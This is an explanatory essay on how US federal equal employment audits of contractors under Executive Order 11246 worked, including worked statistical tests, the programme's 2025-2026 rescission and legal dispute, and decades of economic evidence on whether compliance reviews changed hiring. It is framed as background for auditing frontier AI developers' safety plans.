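# What Decades of Document-Based Equal Employment Audits Suggest About Auditing AI Developers

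## How did the federal equal employment audits work?

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which barred companies with federal contracts from discriminating by race, creed, colour or national origin. A 1967 amendment added sex. The order also required "affirmative action", meaning active steps to find and remove whatever kept minority workers and women out of a firm's jobs. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), an agency of the Labor Department, enforced the order, mainly by requiring contractors to write a yearly affirmative action plan and then auditing a small share of those contractors. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OFCCP rescinded the regulations under it, effective 26 October 2026.

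### Who wrote a plan, and what went into it

The order covered almost any firm with more than $10,000 in federal contracts, but fewer firms had to write a plan. *Affirmative Action Programs*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, required plans from contractors outside construction that had at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more. These contractors had 120 days from the start of the contract to write an affirmative action plan for each establishment, or separate workplace, and had to update every plan yearly. The plans covered the whole workforce, including employees who did not work on the federal contract. Construction firms wrote no plan and instead worked toward percentages set by the government, including a target for women to work 6.9% of the hours in each trade.

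The $50,000 threshold dates from 1968 and never rose with inflation, so contracts of smaller and smaller real value brought firms under the rules. By the programme's end, the plan rules applied to roughly 102,000 establishments outside construction, according to OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), the rule that closed it. Covered firms of all kinds employed about 32 million people, around a fifth of American workers.

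In the first half of a plan, the contractor charted its departments, with the sex and race of the people in each, and sorted its job titles into "job groups" with similar duties, pay and prospects. For each job group, it calculated the percentage of women and of minorities and estimated their "availability", meaning their percentage among people qualified for the work. Where the actual percentage was lower than their availability, it set a placement goal, a numerical hiring target for that job group. In the second half, the contractor named an official responsible for the plan, searched its hiring, promotion, dismissal and pay records for disparities, described what it would do about them, and set up an internal audit to track progress.

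What an audit found depended heavily on choices the contractor made before any official saw the plan, such as how to group jobs. OFCCP's *Government Contractors, Affirmative Action Requirements* (2000), which rewrote the plan rules, gives the example of a firm with 300 professionals. Women held 33% of these jobs against an availability of 30%, so the group as a whole showed no shortfall. But women were only 20% of the financial analysts, against an availability of 32%, and 20% of the electrical engineers, against 28%. A surplus of women among accountants and human resource specialists hid both gaps in the combined figure. OFCCP therefore let only contractors with fewer than 150 employees use the broad categories of the EEO-1 report, the annual headcount by job category, sex and race that larger employers file with the government.

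The contractor also defined its own recruitment area. It had to give a short written reason and could not draw the area in a way that excluded women or minorities, but OFCCP acknowledged that a slightly different boundary could substantially raise or lower availability.

### A placement goal, worked through

For example, a firm might have a job group of 50 technicians, 6 of whom (12%) are minority workers. It fills 60% of these jobs from outside, where minorities are 22% of the skilled people in the area, and 40% by promotion from a lower grade, where they are 17% of workers. Weighting the two sources gives an availability of 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 17% = 20%. At that rate, the expected number of minority technicians is 10, so the firm is 4 short.

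Is 4 enough to require a goal? That depended on the yardstick, and OFCCP accepted four of them and let the contractor choose.

| Yardstick | Applied to 6 of 50, against 20% | Goal required? |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 12% is below 20% | Yes |
| One whole person | 4 people short | Yes |
| 80 percent rule | 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, below 80% | Yes |
| Two standard deviations | 4 ÷ 2.8 = 1.4, below 2 | No |

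The 2.8 in the last row is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), the standard deviation of the number of minority workers if 50 people were picked at random from the available pool. Two firms with identical workforces could write different plans, one with a goal and one without, and both would comply. Women's organisations and a labour union objected to this in 2000 and asked for the "any difference" test to apply to every firm, but OFCCP continued to let firms choose which test to use.

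A firm that did need a goal had to aim for minorities to make up at least 20% of the year's placements in that job group, which is much easier than reaching a workforce that is 20% minority. With 10 openings, the target is 2 people. If the 10 people who left had the same mix as the whole group and the firm hit its target exactly, the minority share would rise from 12% to 13.6% in a year.

Missing the target carried no penalty in itself. The Code of Federal Regulations states that "quotas are expressly forbidden", and an employer could not use a goal to justify preferring anyone by race or sex. OFCCP was supposed to judge whether the contractor had made a good-faith effort to meet the target, and the contractor kept the documentation of that effort.

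### From scheduling letter to sanction

OFCCP began a compliance review, its audit of an establishment, by sending a scheduling letter. In the 2014 version, OFCCP asked for the current plan, the companion plans that two separate statutes require for disabled workers and veterans, and a list of supporting data, all within 30 days. A contractor that missed the deadline risked enforcement for that alone.

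An officer then carried out a desk audit of the submitted papers at the agency's offices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance evaluations*, the officer determines whether the plan includes every required element, whether it is reasonable, and whether the plan and its supporting documents meet the agency's standards. The officer also screened the employment figures. Mitratech, a compliance vendor, describes a spreadsheet that flagged any job group where one group's selection rate was under 80% of the favoured group's or the gap reached two standard deviations.

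If the desk audit left questions open, the officer could visit the workplace, interview employees and managers, copy records, and then take material away for further analysis. The officer also used the visit to verify that the contractor had put the plan into practice. But OFCCP's manual, in *1A00 Types of Compliance Evaluations*, allowed a review to close after the desk audit. A contractor whose papers raised no questions could therefore pass without anyone visiting to check whether the workplace followed the plan, though the hiring and pay data gave the officer some view of results.

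An officer who suspected discrimination first sent a predetermination notice, which set out the preliminary findings and invited a reply. If the reply did not settle the matter, the officer sent a notice of violation. OFCCP's *Nondiscrimination Obligations of Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* (2020) wrote these steps into regulation and required stronger evidence for both notices. With some exceptions, the agency now needed qualitative evidence and a numerical disparity large enough to matter in practice. One example of qualitative evidence in the rule is a company president's email telling managers that women could not lift heavy objects and would have accidents in the stockroom.

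The regulations encouraged settling violations through a negotiated conciliation agreement. The contractor promised in writing to take specific actions by set dates, and could owe back pay to the people it had turned away or underpaid. Once the agency approved the agreement, it could treat the contractor as compliant for as long as the contractor followed it.

If a contractor would not settle, OFCCP issued a notice giving it 30 days to show cause why enforcement should not begin. The case could then go to an administrative law judge in the Labor Department, and from there to a review board. The government could publish the names of offenders, cancel or suspend their contracts, refer them to the Justice Department or, at the extreme, debar them, shutting them out of future federal contracts. Debarment was rare and would come late, since the average discrimination case took more than three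 years to resolve and even an alleged technical violation took more than 14 months.

Contractors outside construction spent about $955 million a year on record-keeping and about $17 million on conciliation agreements. Record-keeping cost so much more because every covered establishment wrote a plan, while OFCCP reviewed under 2% of contractors a year. The agency estimates that a first plan took 108 hours to write and that answering a scheduling letter took 37.5 hours.

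### A hiring test, worked through

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the firm hires 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 20% for men and 10% for women, a ratio of 0.5, far below the 0.8 threshold.

The standard-deviation test compares that gap with what chance would produce. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of the common hiring rate is 60 out of 400, or 15%. For two groups of 200, the standard deviation of the difference in rates is then √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.036. The observed gap of 0.10 is 2.8 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 200 tries.

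The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the firm had hired 4 of 20 men and 2 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be only 0.9 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. If a very large employer hired 20% of 20,000 men and 19% of 20,000 women, the ratio would be 0.95 and the gap 2.5 standard deviations. Cases like the second are the reason for looking at practical significance, which OFCCP defined as whether a disparity reflects meaningful harm to the disfavoured group. One measure of practical significance was the shortfall in jobs. In the original example, women would have filled 30 of the 60 posts at equal hiring rates, so the shortfall was 10.

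A result of 2.8 makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out any other. Suppose the 400 people had applied for two jobs, one easy to get and one hard. For the easy job, the firm hired 36 of 120 men and 12 of 40 women, 30% of each. For the hard one, it hired 4 of 80 men and 8 of 160 women, 5% of each. The totals are still 40 men and 20 women, but the firm hired men and women at the same rate for each job. Differences in qualifications can have a similar effect.

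The agency's instructions to its staff took account of this. The 2013 manual, as Mitratech quotes it, warned officers not to confuse a low ratio with "adverse impact", the term for a selection practice that screens out one group disproportionately. A later edition, OFCCP's *2M Employment Activity Data Requirements*, has the officer map the hiring process step by step. If applicants need a diploma, then take a test, then have an interview, the officer compares pass rates at each step, counting only the people who reached it. Once the officer finds the step that causes the disparity, the contractor gets a chance to show that the step relates to the job. The question of unlawful discrimination is decided only after that.

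The manual's guidance is less reliable when a disparity is not statistically significant. OFCCP tells officers that discrimination is highly unlikely when such a disparity appears in subjective decisions. That may be fair for a pool of thousands, but it is wrong for the firm with 20 applicants of each sex, because a test that small would usually miss even a halved hiring rate. No such test could count people who never applied, for instance because the firm recruited by word of mouth. The contractor also supplied the figures being tested.

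### Origins, abolition and the legal dispute

In the programme's early years, the agencies that awarded contracts reviewed their own contractors. In 1978 the government moved that work into OFCCP, which ran it until 21 January 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14173. The order revoked Executive Order 11246, directed OFCCP to stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action, and allowed firms to keep complying with the old rules for 90 days. Executive Order 14398, issued in March 2026, requires a contract clause prohibiting disparate treatment by race or ethnicity. Contractors must provide access to records and risk cancellation or debarment if they break the clause. Contracting agencies enforce it, much as they carried out the reviews before 1978. The final rule of August 2026 then rescinded the old regulations. Federal law still prohibits job discrimination, and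 contractors' separate duties towards disabled workers and veterans remain.

The Labor Department's first argument for the rule was that, without the order, its regulations had no authority. At least one lawyer who had supported the order agreed. The Department also argued that much of the programme had been unlawful all along.

The Department argues that placement goals were government racial classifications, because a firm that fell short of availability exposed itself to scrutiny and so had reason to hire by race. Under the Constitution, courts uphold such classifications only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, such as remedying identified past discrimination. The Department cites a 1998 appeals court decision on broadcasters, which held that even soft numerical targets induce employers to hire with the aim of meeting them. It adds that the goals applied to every industry,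 lumped all minorities together and had no end date. It also cites the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions. Its remaining objections are statutory. It argues that the goals pushed employers towards decisions that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids, and that Congress had never authorised either the affirmative action rules or the agency's power to seek back pay in its own hearings.

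Defenders of the programme dispute the premise in comments that OFCCP summarises. The National Women's Law Center and allied groups replied that the rules required firms only to identify gaps and take steps to understand the barriers behind them, and did not allow goals to justify quotas or preferences. OFCCP itself had told a contractors' association in 2000 that goals were not a device for proportional results. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that the 2023 ruling concerned admissions and had no bearing on contractors. A nurses' union argued that Congress gave the plans statutory standing in 1972, when it limited the government's power to withhold contracts from firms with approved plans. The Department reads that provision as a restraint on agencies, not a grant of power. Other commenters said the audits uncovered discrimination that would otherwise have stayed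 hidden.

This dispute is partly about law and partly about whether written goals, backed by a possible audit, changed whom firms hired. The second question also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they write their own safety plans and governments increasingly ask them to show that they follow those plans. The contractor programme ran long enough, and produced enough workforce data, for economists and sociologists to measure the effects of checking such documents.

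## Did audits change whom contractors hired in the first fifteen years?

Most investigators who studied how the government ran the programme in the 1970s thought it was failing. *The Effectiveness of Equal Employment Law and Affirmative Action Regulation* (Leonard, 1985) recounts a 1975 warning from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that sanctions were so rare that contractors might conclude nobody meant to enforce the rules. But most economists who studied contractors' workforces found that Black men's employment grew somewhat faster at contractors than at other firms. Only the last of the main studies found that compliance reviews had helped Black men gain on white men.

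### Comparing changes instead of levels

The economists worked from EEO-1 reports, on which employers also marked whether they held federal contracts. They could have learned little about the executive order's effect by directly comparing contractors' workforces with everyone else's, because the two groups did different work in different places. *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment and Turnover* (Leonard, 1983), an early draft of the last of the main studies, reports that in 1974 the average contractor establishment had 271 employees and the average non-contractor establishment had 186. White women made up 28% of the workforce at the contractor establishment and 39% at the non-contractor one.

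So researchers compared growth between two years. Subtracting the earlier year's figures from the later year's removes the effect of anything about a workplace that stays fixed, such as a steel mill always having employed fewer women than a department store.

Subtraction doesn't account for things that make one workforce change faster than another, so the researchers added statistical controls, usually for size, region and growth. Ashenfelter and Heckman (1974), in *Measuring the Effect of an Antidiscrimination Program*, found that between 1966 and 1970 Black men's employment, relative to white men's, rose about 20% more in the North Central states than in the South, which they attributed to migration. They found that holding a federal contract had an effect of 3.3%, so a study that ignored region could easily have mistaken the effect of migration for an effect of policy.

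Any difference in trend between contractors and other firms that the controls miss biases the estimate. Managers who had already decided to recruit more Black workers may also have been more eager to hold contracts, or less worried about the obligations. The Civil Rights Act covered both groups of firms, but lawsuits under it may have affected one more than the other. A programme this large also changes the labour market for firms outside it, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. Ashenfelter and Heckman therefore said that they could measure only whether the order affected contractors and other firms differently, not how much it had improved Black workers' position in the country as a whole.

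### The first estimates, 1966 to 1973

Ashenfelter and Heckman matched the 1966 and 1970 reports of 40,445 employers, combining each employer's sites within a county. The matching was rough. For example, New Jersey Bell's 4,617 employees in Trenton were left out because the company reported for the whole state in one year and by county in the other.

Among employers with at least one Black man and one white man in both years, Black men's employment relative to white men's rose 3.3% more at contractors than at non-contractors over the four years. The long-run estimate of 12.9% is an extrapolation. It assumes that a firm closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current and eventual workforce in each period, here about a quarter every four years, and this assumption cannot be tested with data from only two years.

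They found a clearer effect among employers that had no Black men in 1966. In this group, contractors were 9 percentage points more likely than other firms to have hired at least one by 1970. That makes sense because the complete absence of Black men is the easiest shortfall for an official to notice. They found no significant improvement in the kinds of jobs Black men held.

Two studies published in 1976 gave very different answers. *The Federal Attack on Labor Market Discrimination* (Brown 1981) puts their results in comparable terms. Goldstein and Smith, who covered 1970 to 1972, found almost no contractor effect on Black men relative to white men, about 0.04% a year. Heckman and Wolpin, who studied the Chicago area in 1972 and 1973, found an effect of 8.8% in a single year, and a negative effect for Black women.

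Goldstein and Smith suggested that the results may differ so much because jobs were scarcer during the period they studied, or because contractors had learned to document good-faith efforts without changing much. Brown doubts the first explanation. Manufacturers were still hiring 2.9 new workers a month for every 100 they employed, down from 3.8 in the late 1960s, which gave them plenty of opportunity to change the makeup of their workforces. The second explanation is hard to test with headcounts.

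The estimates may also simply be unstable from year to year. Brown used Heckman and Wolpin's Chicago averages to compare two periods. From 1970 to 1972, Black men's relative employment grew 1.2% less at contractors than at other firms, but from 1972 to 1973 it grew 7.0% more. Black women's relative employment grew 4.9% more at contractors in the first period and 9.1% less in the second. No change in enforcement would plausibly help Black men and hurt Black women that abruptly. Heckman and Wolpin handled the statistics more carefully than most economists, but an estimate from one city in one year still deserves little weight.

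Brown concludes that the contractor effect on Black men was positive but probably no more than 10% even in the long run. It bothered him that nobody could find the mechanism. If the programme worked, either the government was giving contracts to firms with better records or compliance reviews were pushing firms with worse records to improve. Heckman and Wolpin's estimates imply that a firm whose workforce was 10% Black men, instead of the usual 7.6%, would have a 3.604% yearly chance of becoming a contractor, instead of 3.6%. None of the early studies that tested compliance reviews found a significant gain for Black men relative to white men.

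Some later summaries, including *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006), count Goldstein and Smith as evidence that reviews worked. The disagreement is over whether to measure Black men's gains relative to white men's. According to a 1983 memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Affirmative Action Studies*, a folder from the White House files of William Barr, Goldstein and Smith found that reviewed firms added Black men and white men alike, at the expense of white women. Black men's employment did rise, but not relative to white men's.

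### Leonard's study of 1974 to 1980

By the mid-1970s the government was enforcing the order more actively and had begun to apply it seriously to women. Leonard (1984), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment*, compared the 1974 and 1980 reports of 68,690 establishments with more than 16 million employees. He also had a large set of records, mostly unavailable to earlier researchers, showing which establishments officials had reviewed.

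The table gives each group's average share of the workforce, before any controls. The figures for white women come from the 1983 draft, and Kalev and Dobbin quote the rest from the published paper.

| Group | Contractors, 1974 to 1980 | Other firms, 1974 to 1980 | Extra change at contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 5.8% to 6.7% | 5.3% to 5.9% | +0.3 points |
| Black women | 3.0% to 4.5% | 4.7% to 5.9% | +0.3 points |
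| White women | 27.6% to 28.8% | 39.4% to 40.0% | +0.6 points |
| White men | 58.3% to 53.3% | 44.8% to 41.3% | −1.5 points |

Most of the change at contractors also happened at other firms. Black men's share rose by 0.9 points at contractors and 0.6 points elsewhere, so at most a third of the rise at contractors could be a contractor effect. Black women's share grew by 50% at contractors and about 26% elsewhere, but that gap is partly due to how few Black women contractors employed to begin with.

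Leonard then controlled for size, growth, industry, region, the mix of occupations and whether the establishment belonged to a larger company. The next table shows the effect of being a contractor and the added effect of a review separately. Its last column gives the review effect from the 1983 draft, in which he used the same establishments but predicted each group's share of the workforce instead of the growth in its numbers.

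| Group | Contractor effect on employment growth over six years | Added effect of a review | Added effect of a review on workforce share, 1983 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +3.8% | +7.9% | +1.03 points |
| Black women | +12.3% | +6.1% | +0.66 points |
| Other minority men | +7.9% | +15.2% | −0.23 points |
| White women | +2.8% | Negative, significant | +1.34 points |
| White men | −1.2% | Small, not significant | −1.43 points |

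In a workplace with 50 Black men in 1974, contractor status would add about two more by 1980, and a review would add about four more. At an unreviewed contractor, Black men's gain relative to white men is about 0.8% a year, almost exactly the rate Ashenfelter and Heckman found for the late 1960s.

Reviews had a larger effect on Black men's employment than contractor status did, but they reached few workplaces. Officials reviewed 6.8% of contractor establishments, and those establishments employed 17.4% of the contractors' workers. Leonard estimates that, averaged across all contractor establishments, the programme raised Black men's employment by 0.84% a year, of which 0.62% would have occurred without the direct effect of reviews. Roughly three quarters of the measured effect therefore came with contractor status. That status involved writing a plan, setting goals and knowing that a review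 might come, and Leonard could not separate the effects of these with his data.

Leonard reported in 1985 that reviews had a significantly negative effect on white women's employment, though summaries, including Kalev and Dobbin's, often call the effect "negligible". He also said the result was sensitive to how he set up the equation, and in his 1983 draft the effect is positive and significant. He suggested that the negative result may have arisen because reviewers asked each firm to beat its own previous year, not the average for its industry, which would have been easy when women were entering the workforce in large numbers. That could explain why reviews did little for white women, but it's harder to see why it would make them worse off.

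The effect on other minority men also changes sign between the two equations. Leonard estimated in the draft that the programme had raised contractors' demand for Black men relative to white men by 14.8% over the six years, but lowered the estimate to 6.5% in the later version. The positive effects of reviews on Black men and Black women appear in both versions, which is a good reason to trust their direction more than any particular figure.

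Such an effect would mean little if firms hired Black workers for the reviewer's visit and dismissed them afterwards. Leonard mentions testimony about Black construction workers "bicycling" from one project to the next ahead of the officials. To check for similar behavior elsewhere, he compared hires and departures in 2,240 establishments that completed reviews in 1978. Among craft workers, Black men were 6.7% of hires and 5.2% of departures. Their share of departures was not significantly larger than their share of hires in any occupation. This is evidence against such temporary hiring, at least in the year of the review, though he had no comparable figures for unreviewed firms.

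### Did firms just relabel jobs?

Contractors filled in the EEO-1 forms themselves and had a reason to make them look good. Smith and Welch, two economists sceptical of the programme's effect, argued in 1984 that employers had moved jobs with many minority or female workers into higher categories on the form. A firm that renamed its senior clerks "managers" would appear to have promoted them.

The relabelling objection concerns a particular finding. In a companion paper, *Employment and Occupational Advance Under Affirmative Action*, Leonard (1984) studied nearly 10,000 establishments and concluded that in the late 1970s the programme had raised minority employment in skilled white-collar jobs, which the earlier studies had not found. Relabelling could produce that result but not the results on total employment, because changing a clerk's job title does not change the number of employees.

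Leonard conceded that if contractors relabelled jobs faster than other firms did, he had overstated the advance. But he replied that pure relabelling would show up as Black losses in the lower categories, and he generally saw none. Black men's share rose faster at contractors in all but two occupations. This test is reasonable but not strong, because a contractor that was also hiring more Black workers into low-grade jobs would refill the categories that relabelling had emptied. And one of the two exceptions was labourers, the lowest category, where some relabelling would be expected to show.

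His second reply was better because it used the Current Population Survey, which collects its answers from households, so an employer's relabelling cannot affect it. He found that minority men's wages were higher relative to white men's in cities and industries where contractors employed a larger share of workers, and that better occupations accounted for the difference. The effect was not always significant.

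Firms had an incentive to misreport their employees' race or sex, as Leonard pointed out in the draft. A rough comparison with the census showed no marked exaggeration of women's or Black men's employment. This suggests the overall numbers weren't badly distorted, but contractors and other firms could still have differed slightly in how honestly they reported. Even a slight difference could matter, because the effects at issue are also small.

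### Did contractors take workers from other firms?

If a contractor hires a Black machinist away from another firm, Black employment rises at the contractor and falls at the other firm. The study counts the move twice, even though total Black employment hasn't changed.

Brown uses a model by the economist Richard Freeman to show how badly a comparison of contractors with other firms could mislead. Suppose contractors employ 60% of all workers, and the order raises their demand for Black workers relative to white workers by 10% at any given wage, but no additional Black workers are available. Contractors then bid up Black workers' relative wages. If each 1% rise in those wages cuts every firm's relative demand by 1%, wages settle 6% higher. Contractors end up with 4% more Black workers relative to white workers, and other firms with 6% fewer. A study that compares the two groups will report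 a 10% effect, even though the total number of Black workers employed has not changed.

Now suppose that plenty of Black workers are unemployed and wages don't change. Contractors hire 10% more Black workers and other firms lose none. The study again reports 10%, so we can't tell from the headcounts which of the two cases happened.

Black workers gain either way, through higher pay if contractors only hired them away from other employers, and through more jobs if total Black employment rose. Wage data should help show which happened. Smith and Welch tested whether Black men's relative pay rose faster in industries that sold more of their output to the federal government, and found that outside the South it rose more slowly. That contradicts both Freeman's model and Leonard's later wage results. But their equations also imply that in 1960, before the order existed, Black men's relative earnings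 were between 42% and 159% higher in the contractor sector than elsewhere. As Brown points out, nobody knows why this advantage was so large or whether it would have lasted without the programme, so its decline is hard to interpret.

In Leonard's figures, Black men and women both increased their share of jobs at non-contractors between 1974 and 1980. Contractors were therefore not visibly drawing Black workers away from other firms, though they may have slowed the increase there. The comparison can also understate the programme's effect, because a firm that improved its hiring in the hope of winning a contract would count as a non-contractor.

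### Headcounts and discrimination

Even if reviews did cause contractors to employ more Black workers, that wouldn't show that the reviews reduced discrimination. One firm may have stopped throwing away applications from qualified Black candidates, another may have started advertising where Black workers would see the job, and a third may have begun to prefer Black applicants over better-qualified white ones, which the rules prohibited. All three would file the same EEO-1 report. A firm that stopped discriminating in a year when it had no vacancies would show no change.

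To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know who applied and how qualified they were, as an officer running a hiring test did. The EEO-1 form records neither, and it doesn't record wages. In the legal dispute, the programme's critics can therefore cite Leonard's numbers as evidence of preferences, while its defenders can cite them as evidence that barriers were coming down.

Leonard tested indirectly whether firms had been hiring weaker candidates to satisfy the government. If they had, the productivity of women and minority workers relative to white men should have fallen as their numbers grew. He found no significant fall, but he said that productivity was poorly measured, and a poor measure will often miss a real change. He called the evidence on this question the least conclusive of any he examined.

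### How the evidence holds up today

Economists now expect more from a comparison of this kind than they did in 1984. They would want several years of data from before a firm became a contractor or had its first review, to check that it wasn't already changing faster than the other firms.

The contractor estimates have no baseline from before the order. A firm that held contracts in 1974 might have been under the order for nine years, so Leonard was comparing the growth of firms already in the programme with the growth of firms outside it. The 1983 draft comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it separates out the establishments that became contractors between 1974 and 1980. Black men's share of the workforce rose only 0.15 points more at these establishments than at those that were never contractors, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose 0.88 points more at establishments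 that were contractors in both years. The new contractors had less time to adjust, and some may have been existing contractors that were previously mislabelled. Still, a modern economist would look at this comparison first, and it shows a weak effect. For women and other minority men, establishments that left contracting generally had larger gains than those that stayed, which Leonard found odd.

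The timing is better for reviews, since most of the recorded ones came after the 1974 headcount. But officials chose whom to review, and the establishments they picked averaged 745 workers, against 239 at other contractors. Their non-white share was also already 24% higher before the review. Leonard controlled for size and growth, but he had no data from earlier years to check whether these workplaces were already changing differently from the others. He understated the effect of reviews if officials chose firms that were falling behind, but he may have overstated it if they chose firms that were expanding and recruiting widely, as his separate work on selection suggests.

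The evidence is also statistically weaker than the sample size suggests. Many of the 68,690 establishments belonged to the same companies, and a head office that changed its hiring policy would change it at dozens of sites at once. Ashenfelter and Heckman had noticed this problem in their own data and thought it unimportant. Researchers today would routinely adjust for it, and some of the smaller effects might then no longer be statistically significant.

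Another objection in the 1983 memo, that Leonard had ignored firms that gave up their contracts, was mistaken. He classified establishments by their status in 1974 and kept those that later stopped being contractors, though he lost those that closed or stopped filing reports. The memo's objection about who counted as a contractor was stronger. In 1974 only 92,000 of an estimated 275,000 contractors identified themselves as such. If the mistakes were random, they would hide part of the programme's effect, but if more conscientious firms were more likely to identify themselves, the mistakes would exaggerate it.

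The programme probably raised Black men's employment at contractors, most likely by less than 1% a year. Two large studies of different periods both found a rate in that range, but they used the same basic design and could share the same bias. Reviews plausibly added to the effect for Black men and Black women, but the evidence for this comes from one dataset. The evidence doesn't establish whether reviews helped or hurt white women.

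## Why did more audits bring less change in the 1980s?

After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, OFCCP roughly doubled the number of compliance reviews, but it had fewer staff and imposed fewer sanctions. Within a few years, Black employment was no longer growing faster at contractors than at other firms. The main study of individual workplaces also found that a first review in the 1970s changed the make-up of management far more than a first review in later decades. The most plausible reason is that reviews became shallower, but penalties and hiring goals weakened at about the same time, and the evidence can't fully separate these causes.

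### How enforcement changed

Reagan officials argued that detailed rules led firms to chase trivial requirements, and that employers would achieve more if they could choose how to comply. OFCCP set out to be less adversarial towards contractors, while giving its own officers higher productivity targets. Kalev and Dobbin collected these figures from earlier work:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
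| Debarments | 13 in fiscal years 1977 to 1980 | 4 in fiscal years 1981 to 1985 |
| People receiving back pay | 4,336 in 1980 | 499 in 1986 |
| Conciliation agreements following violations | 49% in 1980 | 33% in 1985 |

According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Federal Enforcement of Equal Employment Requirements* (1987), OFCCP kept finding violations at the same rate but preferred to resolve them without formal enforcement. Better behaviour by contractors therefore doesn't explain the decline. The commission also reported serious doubts about the quality of the reviews, which even some contractors shared.

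Sources disagree about how many staff OFCCP lost. Kalev and Dobbin write that the agency cut its staff by half, and that it had 835 people in 1996, against 1,700 in 1978. Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, puts the cut between 1979 and 1985 at 10%, with a 20% cut in the budget. Either way, the number of reviews doubled, so officers had much less time for each one. They would have had a quarter as much time with half the staff, or 45% as much after a 10% cut. Leonard (1990), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action Regulation and Equal Employment Law*, explains that OFCCP reached the higher total by doing more desk reviews and fewer in-depth audits.

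The General Accounting Office (GAO) sampled 46 reviews that OFCCP's Chicago offices began in 1980, just before the change. According to GAO's *The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' Enforcement of Executive Order 11246* (1982), a completed review of a contractor outside construction took six months on average. In almost 80% of these reviews, officers asked for more data after the contractor had sent its plan and supporting documents. Over a third of these later requests were for revisions to material the contractor had already submitted, such as its job groups or availability figures.

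These contractors complained that reviews dragged on and that officers didn't properly support their findings, though over 60% said the order had some benefit. The reviews were intrusive, but much of the intrusion was about paperwork. Officers most often cited faults in the plan itself, and cited only a quarter of the contractors for employing too few women or missing their goals for women.

### Contractors lose their lead

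Leonard repeated his comparison of contractors and other firms for 1980 to 1984. He estimated that before 1980, when an establishment's total employment grew by 10%, Black men's employment would grow by 17% at a contractor and 12% elsewhere. After 1980, the figures were 10% at a contractor and 11% elsewhere. The reversal was even larger for Black women. Leonard wrote that it was as though contractors were returning to a growth path that the programme had forced them off.

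He did not claim that weaker enforcement explained all of the wider slowdown in Black economic progress in the 1980s. There was also a deep recession in the early 1980s, and firms often lay off their newest workers first. Contractors that had recently hired more Black workers would have lost more of them whatever OFCCP did, which could account for part of the reversal.

Kurtulus followed more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003, with a gap from 1974 to 1977. She compared each firm's workforce in years with and without a federal contract, after allowing for trends in its industry and region. Over the whole period, becoming a contractor raised Black women's share of the workforce by 0.041 percentage points and Black men's by 0.040. The average contractor in her data had about 1,650 workers, so each increase amounts to less than one extra worker. White women's share fell by 0.12 points.

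These averages combine a rise and a later fall. In 1973, Black women's share was 0.05 points higher at contractors than at comparable firms, and by 1983 it was 0.24 points higher. The difference then fell sharply, dropping below its 1973 level during the 1980s. For Black men, the decline began in 1981, which fits the change of government well, and a slow recovery began in 1995. Unless the difference for Black women peaked before 1983, its high level that year is hard to reconcile with Leonard's finding of an especially sharp reversal between 1980 and 1984.

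Kurtulus also found that firms kept their larger Black workforces in the year they lost a contract and the year after. This suggests that the changes outlasted the obligation, although two years is a short period to judge by. The result is also somewhat at odds with her finding that the gain for Black women had disappeared by the fourth year of holding a contract.

Not every study finds a lasting decline. Kalev and Dobbin cite work by Rodgers and Spriggs, who estimated that contractor status added 0.83 points to the Black share of employment in 1982 and 1.36 points in 1992. But Rodgers and Spriggs compared different firms in the same year, so lasting differences between contractors and other firms could affect their estimates more than Kurtulus's.

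### Managers at 814 workplaces

Kurtulus had no data on which firms OFCCP reviewed. Kalev and Dobbin collected data on reviews by drawing a random sample of establishments in nine industries and interviewing human resources managers at 833 of them in 2002, a response rate of 67%. Interviewers asked whether the establishment had ever had a compliance review or a Title VII discrimination lawsuit, when the first one came and how many there had been. Kalev and Dobbin then matched the answers to annual EEO-1 reports, which gave them 18,474 yearly records on 814 establishments from 1971 to 2002. About a third of the establishments had been through a review and two thirds had faced a lawsuit.

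They measured outcomes by who held management jobs. In the average establishment, white men's share of these jobs fell from 82% in 1971 to 61% in 2002. White women's share rose from 15% to 26%, Black men's from 1.3% to 3.1% and Black women's from 0.4% to 2.0%.

For each group, they modelled the odds of being in management. If a group holds a share *p* of the jobs, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). In simplified form, the model is:

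log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = establishment effect + year effect + *b* × (1 after the first review, 0 before) + other factors

The establishment effect, usually called a fixed effect, serves the same purpose as subtracting one year from another in the earlier studies, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all workplaces. So *b* measures how much a workplace changed after its first review, compared with how much other workplaces changed over the same years.

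Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the factor by which the odds are multiplied. For white women at workplaces first reviewed in the 1970s, *b* is 0.296 and the factor is 1.34, so their odds rose by 34%. If white women held 15% of management jobs, their odds were 15/85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 1.34 gives 0.237, which corresponds to a share of about 19%. A first review in the 1980s has a *b* of 0.075 and would raise the same 15% to only 16%.

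The table converts all the coefficients this way. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Change in odds of being in management | First review 1971–1980 | First review 1981–1992 | First review 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | +34% | +8% | (+5%) |
| Black women | +18% | (−4%) | (+3%) |
| Black men | +28% | (+5%) | (+2%) |
| White men | −13% | −8% | (0%) |

The model also includes the number of reviews, and each review, including the first, raises the odds for Black women and Black men by about a further 3%. Later reviews may therefore have done some good even where the table shows no significant effect.

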